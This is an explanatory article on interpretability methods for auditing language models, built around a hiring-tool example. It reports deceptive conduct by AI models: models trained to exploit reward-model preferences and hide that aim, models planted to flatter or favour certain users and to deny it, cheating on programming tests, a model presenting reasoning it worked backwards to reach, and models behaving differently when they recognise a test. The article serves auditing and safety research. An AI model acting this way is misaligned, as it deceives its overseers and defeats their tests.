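$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Steering adds $\alpha$ times a direction to the model's internal state, and ablation removes the state's component along that direction. In the toy model, the gap direction is $v$ = (0, 1). Ablating it turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), and the score stays at 62. If the model had instead computed 50 + 4$h_1$ − 6$h_2$, ablation would have raised the score from 56 to 62, and the auditor would know that the gap had lowered this applicant's score by six points.

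Pushing a model's internal state far enough in almost any direction can disrupt its output, so researchers compare the effect of their chosen push with that of equally large pushes in random directions. A stricter test is to swap one concept for another of the same kind, because the model should then give one particular new answer rather than just a different one.

Steering and ablation also support different claims. If adding the gap direction lowers scores, the direction can affect the model, but the applicant's score of 62 may have had another cause. Ablating the direction while the model scores her résumé tests her case more directly, but it can miss a real influence if the model also represents the gap elsewhere, just as some models can recall a fact through more than one set of layers. If the direction mixes gaps with age, either test would change both at once.

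### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor can build probes only for properties she thinks of. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone and tries to undo superposition by rewriting them as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can attach an autoencoder to almost any part of a model, including the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each place and leave the model unchanged.

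The input is a collection of activation vectors $x$, recorded while the model processes a large amount of text. In the standard version, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

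$$L = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i |z_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards low total activation, which in practice leaves most latents at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

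For each token, the autoencoder returns a short list of active latents and their strengths. The latents are identified only by number. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They may also look at which output tokens it makes more probable. A second language model can propose labels for thousands of latents, and researchers can test a label by using it to predict where the latent will be active in new text.

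Labels are easy to get wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of dictionary to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. Because there are only 10,000 such sums, they could check exactly when each latent was active. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling from example passages alone. For instance, they had thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers cannot check a label like "unreliable worker" this completely, or the latent that they have linked to Black patients.

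An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately but divide them unhelpfully. One fault is splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" but found no latent that was active in all twelve. Latents also became narrower as the dictionary grew. An auditor who ablated one latent for employment gaps might therefore remove the model's representation only of gaps described in a particular way.

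The sparsity penalty can directly cause absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose direction $g$ represents nursing and direction $s$ represents work with children, and $s$ appears only in nursing texts. The two directions are at right angles and have length 1, and a text about children's nursing has activations $g + s$. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead have a latent for children's nursing with direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$. That latent can reconstruct the same vector by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the total to about 1.41 and leaves the nursing latent at zero.

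Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The resulting latent appears to represent "nursing" in most passages but is inactive for children's nurses. Ameisen and colleagues mention a similar latent for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who saw no activity from the nursing latent on a children's nurse's résumé might wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised the applicant as a nurse.

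The latents can also vary between training runs, because different dictionaries can have almost the same loss and the random starting weights help determine which one training reaches. One run might use an extra latent to separate children's nurses from other nurses, while another might use it for people who work nights. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known faults of sparse autoencoders, along with latents that never activate and latents that duplicate one another. A latent that appears in several runs is better evidence about the model than one that appears in a single run.

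### Tracing a path from prompt to answer

A list of active latents does not show how they led to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that predicts what the model's MLP layers write instead of copying the activations it receives. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes its latents $a^\ell$ and its estimate $\hat{y}^\ell$ of that layer's MLP output as

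$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. A latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so one latent can represent a calculation that the model repeats across layers. Training again minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

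Swapping the MLP layers for the transcoder gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to label, but the copy is far from exact. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was about 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer model, but its replacement still chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

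To study one prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", and they copy the original model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. The corrected model then produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Within the corrected model, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

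$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. For example, a latent that promotes the answer "Austin" might receive 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" latent, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "say a capital" latent and 1 from an error node. Its total input is then 6, and the researchers can't explain a sixth of it. Drawing every contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep roughly the most influential tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

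*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to an unfinished sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added "Austin". The graph showed that the model reached this answer by two routes at once. In one, it worked out the state first, as latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The other route used a memorised link that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

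After settling on their labels and groups of latents, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

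In the strongest test, the researchers identified latents for California from a prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas latents. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer, so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in some places that were not US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those latents fit less naturally into the same circuit.

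To check how well the graphs predict such tests in general, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another with the measured effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew much larger over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model supports it.

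### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes influence latents, but the graph cannot show what caused the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with two scores. Completeness is the share of inputs to important nodes that comes from readable sources. Replacement is stricter and rises with the share of paths that are readable all the way from the prompt to the answer. One representative graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. A single unreadable step makes an explanation incomplete, so losing a fifth of the inputs can mean losing a much larger share of complete explanations.

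Unusual text leaves more of the model's computation unexplained. In one example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent the unexplained computation, so the researchers could see the refusal but not trace it back to the request.

A graph that holds attention patterns fixed also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. In one example, the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to latents marking the text after "(B)", but did not explain why the model had attended to that option. Attention may be crucial in a hiring tool too, because the tool has to compare a job description with many parts of a résumé. A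 graph could show that six years of ward work raised a candidate's score without showing why the model gave little attention to another job.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, and may not hold for newer models or better dictionaries.

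Attribution graphs also show only active latents, though an inactive one can be the reason for an answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. For Jordan, latents for known entities suppress the "can't answer" latents, which would otherwise lead the model to decline.

This mechanism could explain some invented answers. If a name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity latents, they may suppress "can't answer" even when the model lacks the fact it needs, and the model will then guess. The ordinary graph would show what promoted the guess but not why the model didn't refuse. To find that out, the researchers had to compare prompts in which the "can't answer" latents were active with prompts in which they were not. An auditor who studied only the wrong answer would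 have no such comparison and might not know which of millions of inactive latents to look for.

### Asking a model to describe its activations

Labelling latents takes a lot of work, and a list of labels doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Activation verbalisers instead produce text directly. Patchscopes, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, uses a model to interpret its own activations. A researcher saves an activation vector from one run, such as the one at the end of a person's name. She then starts a second run with a prompt like "Describe the following: x", replaces the activation at "x" with the saved vector, and lets the model continue. If it writes "a German politician", the vector probably contained information about somebody like Angela Merkel.

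The researcher can ask any question in the second prompt without collecting labelled examples. But the model may decode the vector incorrectly if she inserts it at a layer other than its original one or words the second prompt badly.

LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers might instruct a model to answer as a cautious doctor, save its activations, and write questions and answers about how it was behaving. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to give those answers from the activations. Given new activations, the copy can answer a question such as "What is the model's attitude to this user?" with a sentence. Another approach trains a model to describe an activation vector in words, so that a second model can rebuild the vector from the description. The accuracy of the rebuilt vector gives some indication of how much information the description preserved.

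The main danger is that a verbaliser will write a plausible account with no basis in the activations. Suppose an auditor inserts the vector from an applicant's name into a prompt about whether the person is reliable. Even if the vector holds only the name, the model can draw on associations stored in its weights during this second run and answer "often late for work". The auditor might take this as evidence of how the hiring model scored the résumé, when the model may not have made that association until her question prompted it.

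A verbaliser trained on examples can make a similar mistake by learning which answers are common. To check for this, researchers can give it activations from unrelated text, or none at all, and see whether its answers change. They also need cases where they know the right answer and the surrounding text doesn't reveal it. Even an accurate description, like a successful probe, shows only that the activations contained the information, not whether the model used it.

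In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) acknowledge that free-text methods can describe relationships and concepts that need several words, but note that these methods require more computation and carry an additional risk of confabulation. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, does not produce sentences, but its output is more closely linked to the model's computation.

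### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes an activation vector from a middle layer and returns a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the middle layer, much as Geva and colleagues did with the vector for Joe Montana. The logit lens works poorly in early layers because the model may represent a concept there in different coordinates than it uses at the end.

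The new method estimates the change of coordinates. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in the residual stream $h_{\ell,i}$ at token $i$ would affect $h_{L,j}$, the final residual stream at the same token or a later token $j$. They average the results over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i \leq j}{\mathrm{average}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

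The matrix $J_\ell$ converts a vector at layer $\ell$ into its typical effect on the final layer. In its last step, the model normally uses norm, the matrix $W_U$ and softmax to turn a vector into token probabilities. Averaging over many prompts matters because an effect measured on one prompt mixes a concept's general meaning with its use in that prompt.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, and at the final layer the first raises "carpet" and the second raises "spider". If the layers in between exchange the two numbers, then

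$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens would read the vector (3, 1) as "carpet", while the Jacobian lens reads it correctly as "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

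The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 factual prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step. It produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might simply contain some of the answer "6", so they compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which supports the idea that the model used the concept to compute the answer.

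Another experiment shows that much of a probe's direction may be irrelevant to the output. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a probe direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part carried about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

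### When the words do not affect the answer

A concept can appear in the Jacobian lens without affecting the task, so researchers still need to intervene on the model's internal states to test whether it does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

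The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, across eight passages. The model evidently had another representation of the language that was enough to continue the text. A monitor that used only the lens would have detected the same concept in every case, but not the difference in how the model used it.

Gurnee and colleagues argue from such results that these representations form something like a "global workspace". In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, while most processing continues without conscious access. The researchers found that a model could report concepts in its workspace, reason with them and apply them to different questions. When they tested whether it could apply a concept to different questions, the same kind of swap gave the right new answer in 76 of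 192 trials across 16 types of question, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The paper compares function and takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. It also notes that a transformer lacks the recurrent connections that the theory assigns to the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as outside neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, though the Anthropic paper changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results do not show whether models have subjective experience.

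The workspace accounts for only a small part of the activations. About 25 lens directions were typically active at any position, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. The lens produced almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, which could reflect the model itself or a failure of the method. Some of the remaining 90% or more of the variance still matters, since it includes grammar, bookkeeping and whatever allowed the model to keep writing Spanish.

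The output format also limits what the lens can show. Each direction corresponds to one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. A list containing "gap", "childcare" and "reliable" would not show whether the model treated childcare as a good reason for the gap or as a sign of unreliability. Some lists made no sense to the researchers. They consider the lens a useful addition to monitoring but not sufficient alone, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace.

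That possibility seriously limits what the lens can show about the applicant who scored 62. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a wide band of layers, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but its performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and passage extraction barely changed. If scoring a résumé is more like classifying a text than solving a two-step problem, the model might lower the score through computations that never appear in the lens. The auditor could test this by removing the lens directions while the model scores the applicant's résumé. If the score stayed at 62, she would have to look for its causes elsewhere in the activations.

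## What transparency research promises and what it has delivered

Researchers who study the internal states of language models hope to provide four things:

- an inventory of what a model has learned, including things that nobody thought to test for;
- the reason for a particular decision, such as the applicant's score of 62;
- a warning when a model pursues an aim that its developers did not intend and that its answers conceal;
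- evidence about a model that people outside the company can check.

The auditor of the hiring tool could use all of them. But the most convincing results so far come from experiments in which the researchers already knew the right answer, because they had planted it or could work it out. The auditor has no known answer to check her findings against.

### An inventory of what a model has learned

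In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2026) describes this work, which used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents.

Even this dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Rarity explains much of the gap. A concept that appeared once in every $N$ tokens of text had roughly an even chance of getting its own latent, where $N$ is the number of latents that ever became active, about 12 million of the 34 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents for the same chance, and the name of a small nursing college abroad could easily be that rare. Anthropic said at the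 time that finding a full set of features with its existing techniques would take far more computation than training the model had.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so nobody can say what percentage of them a dictionary contains. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in these activations but recovered only 9% of the features. As with the two dictionaries for children's nursing, reproducing the activations accurately did not require finding the right directions.

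Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random. The random versions scored almost as well on the interpretability of their latents, 0.87 against 0.90, and did about as well in tests of probing and editing. Artificial activations may differ from those of a real model in ways that make the features harder to recover. But the random versions' results cast serious doubt on treating a list of sensible-looking latents as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Templeton likewise acknowledges that the team had no rigorous way to check whether its features faithfully captured the model's computations.

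An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts were harmful requests hidden inside unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

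The researchers expected the autoencoder to have an advantage here. A detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, so it should cope better with new ones. The results went the other way:

- a linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts;
- a detector that used a single latent could not even fit its training examples;
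- detectors with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones;
- training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder missed a concept that the model represents, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe found a useful mixture of many concepts.

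The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with brackets, and a detector could have relied on this difference. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods without autoencoders found such faults about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but still expected the technique to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour.

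The probe also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers gave it labelled examples of what they wanted to find. On this evidence, the auditor should use a probe for employment gaps, but she would still need an inventory to find associations she has not thought of.

### A reason for one decision

Circuit tracing has produced the most detailed accounts of single answers. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving a cosine that it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing a value for the cosine that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, although its written reasoning presented this value as calculated. The graph thus revealed a factor that affected the answer and was missing from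 the model's own explanation, which is what an auditor wants to find.

Lindsey and colleagues had such success with about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, they usually had the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it could take longer. If the same share held for résumés, an auditor who traced all 244 applications for an average opening could expect to explain about 61 of the scores. She could not choose which ones, so the applicant who scored 62 might well not be among them.

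A graph may also explain the wrong part of an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that many active latents had obvious roles, such as marking a prompt as mathematical or making the model more likely to output a number. A graph for a résumé could explain well why the model returned a number between 0 and 100, but poorly why it returned 62 rather than 71. Any short reason for a score also omits most of what produced it, and someone has to judge whether the omissions matter.

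### A warning of hidden aims

A model might behave well in every test because it has learned to please whoever scores the test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have such an aim to find out whether auditors could detect it.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues wrote documents claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to satisfy most, but not all, of the preferences. The model also satisfied the ones they had left out. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models favour, not just a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not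 to reveal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not discover the aim.

This is good evidence that extra access can help auditors, but it doesn't show clearly which kind of access matters. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and a single failure could be due to the team as much as to its access. The training data also contained documents describing the strange preferences, which a team could find by searching for the right words. A developer whose model acquired an aim by accident might have no such documents.

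Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in a model with this kind of hidden aim. They expected latents for the reward models' preferences to be active only when a preference was relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Training seemed to have tied the aim to the assistant role. They suggest that auditors could look for ingrained traits by checking which latents are always active in that role.

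A single planted aim cannot show how well a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular trigger. A preference for Russia's interests, for example, affects only discussions of policy. The researchers trained half of the models on documents that described the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers or a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

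The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

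| Tools available | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and many generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many generated openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tool for testing models | 30.9% |
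| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internal states. The white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders, steering and an activation verbaliser, helped with the easiest models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for models with the stricter training.

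More information could make the agent a worse investigator, partly because some tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. In other cases the agent had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The autoencoder correctly showed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating.

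A sparse autoencoder led to one clear improvement, on a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. It raised the agent's success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, because latents related to regulation prompted the agent to ask about the subject. However, two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

Another case is closer to the hiring tool. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Chatting with the models alone rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when Sheshadri and colleagues had the models write the user's side of the conversation, the models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An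 auditor could use the same method on a résumé-scoring model by having it write applications instead of scoring them.

Auditors may still need white-box access despite these results. The agent was a small model, and a human expert or a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. But Barez and colleagues cite a separate study in which activation verbalisers did not clearly help auditing agents. Sheshadri and colleagues note, however, that in an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough for auditors to find models that deliberately did badly in tests.

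In other ways the benchmark may make auditing look too easy. It allows ten guesses, which is generous, and narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces that are easier to find than those of an aim that develops gradually. The main results also all come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden aim, and let $d$ be the share of such aims that the audit detects. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

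$$P(\text{hidden aim} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If an audit with that detection rate found nothing, $p$ would fall only to about 8%. With a detection rate of 58%, which the best tool achieved across all the models, $p$ would fall to about 4.5%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that if circuit tracing found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, since there is a significant chance that the method would have missed one.

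### Evidence an outsider can rely on

If the hospital's supplier hired experts who reported that the hiring tool does not use ethnicity, the auditor would have to decide whether to believe them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that outsiders currently have no standard way to make that decision. They focus on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations.

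Their main example is a dispute about small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, a task like predicting the order of five cards after two successive shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each element as a matrix and combine elements by something like matrix multiplication. In 2024 Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks instead sort elements into blocks and identify the block that contains the answer. Both papers passed peer review, but Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a framework that covers them. Experts disagreed for two years about small networks doing a precisely defined task, so an outsider has little chance of judging a claim about a commercial model from a summary.

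The choice between reasonable methods can reverse a result. Suppose that in a corrupted run about Merkel's mother tongue, "German", "French" and "Dutch" all have a raw score of 0, so each has a probability of one third. Restoring component A adds 2 points to "German" and 3 to "Dutch". Restoring component B adds 1 point to "German" alone. A researcher who measures the lead of "German" over "French" will credit A with 2 points and B with 1. A researcher who measures the probability of "German" will find that B raises it from 33% to 58%, while A lowers it to 26%. Both would be measuring correctly, but they would disagree about which component is more important.

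Lan and colleagues list common faults and a check for each:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fits the chosen examples but fails elsewhere | Test it on altered inputs and on data from other sources |
| The researchers show only favourable cases | Use random samples and report the failures |
| The method would give similar results on a meaningless network | Run it on random models or scrambled labels |
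| The evidence is only a correlation | Change the activations and measure the effect |

Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with random autoencoders is a check of the third kind. It appeared more than two years after researchers began publishing results from sparse autoencoders.

Lan and colleagues don't want to turn these checks into a fixed checklist, because a study could pass it and still be wrong. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that are now scattered across forums and private messages. Experts would develop guidelines from what proved useful there, and each claim would have a record of the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Their precedents are reporting standards for genetic experiments and the GRADE system, which doctors use to rate medical evidence.

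The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't yet give an auditor a standard to apply, and it depends on researchers spending time on other people's results. Barez and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, suggest that a report should state how much of the model it covers, a rule developers could adopt immediately. For example, an outsider can evaluate the claim "We found no circuit for deception among the most influential tenth of the connections," but the same experiment could not show that the whole model has no such circuit.

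Financial firms are a natural place to test whether such evidence is useful outside research, because regulators already expect banks to check the models they use. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays explored how a bank could use mechanistic methods to monitor language models for bias and invented statements, among other purposes. Their work shows that interest extends beyond AI companies. The paper demonstrates possible uses, but a regulator would also need to know how often such a monitor misses a fault.

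### How much understanding is enough

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his description of people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for models that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses in reasoning. He expected the field to develop this in five to ten years, but feared that very powerful systems would arrive sooner. He therefore set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

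By October 2026, researchers had better tools than when Amodei wrote, such as the Jacobian lens. But the words "reliably" and "most" in his goal set a high standard. In AuditBench, which Anthropic researchers helped to build, white-box tools did not find most of the planted behaviours even in the easiest group of models. The goal still looks distant on the public evidence, though the benchmark doesn't test it directly and Anthropic may have better unpublished methods.

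Researchers disagree about whether to aim for anything so comprehensive. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six programmes and estimate when each might have an effect and how well it would withstand a model that misleads its examiners.

| Programme | Aim | Time to impact | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without full understanding | Short | Medium |
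| Ambitious | A complete account of a model's computations | Long | High |
| Developmental | A theory of how abilities form during training | Long | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping behaviour during training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves accurately | Medium | Low |
| Automated | Analysis on a large scale by AI agents | Short | Low |

Supporters of the ambitious programme argue that only a nearly complete account of a model would justify the claim that it has no hidden aim. If researchers understand 30% of a model's computations and find nothing wrong, a dangerous mechanism could still be in the other 70%. Supporters propose to work towards a nearly complete account by meeting first loose and then stricter standards for whether an explanation matches the model. The "high" robustness in the table therefore describes what a finished account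 would have. Barez and colleagues say that the programme's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They also note that training the dictionaries for circuit tracing on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time.

Pragmatic researchers reply that many useful tasks need much less. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test, so researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this recognition and suppressed it during safety tests. They could then see how the model behaved when it apparently did not recognise a test, without having to explain how it recognised one. Smith and colleagues make the same argument for measuring progress by practical tasks. They reason that if a method will one day reveal deception, it should already do something that simpler methods cannot.

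The two programmes differ most over what counts as proof that a model lacks a given tendency. The pragmatic approach suits an auditor who wants to know whether employment gaps lower scores, because she can name the factor, build a probe and test its effect. It is much less useful to someone who must certify that a model has no undesirable tendencies. Barez and colleagues think that developers should generally be free to release services that meet well-defined practical standards, but make an exception for high-stakes uses. Decisions about jobs and medical treatment would be obvious candidates for that exception.

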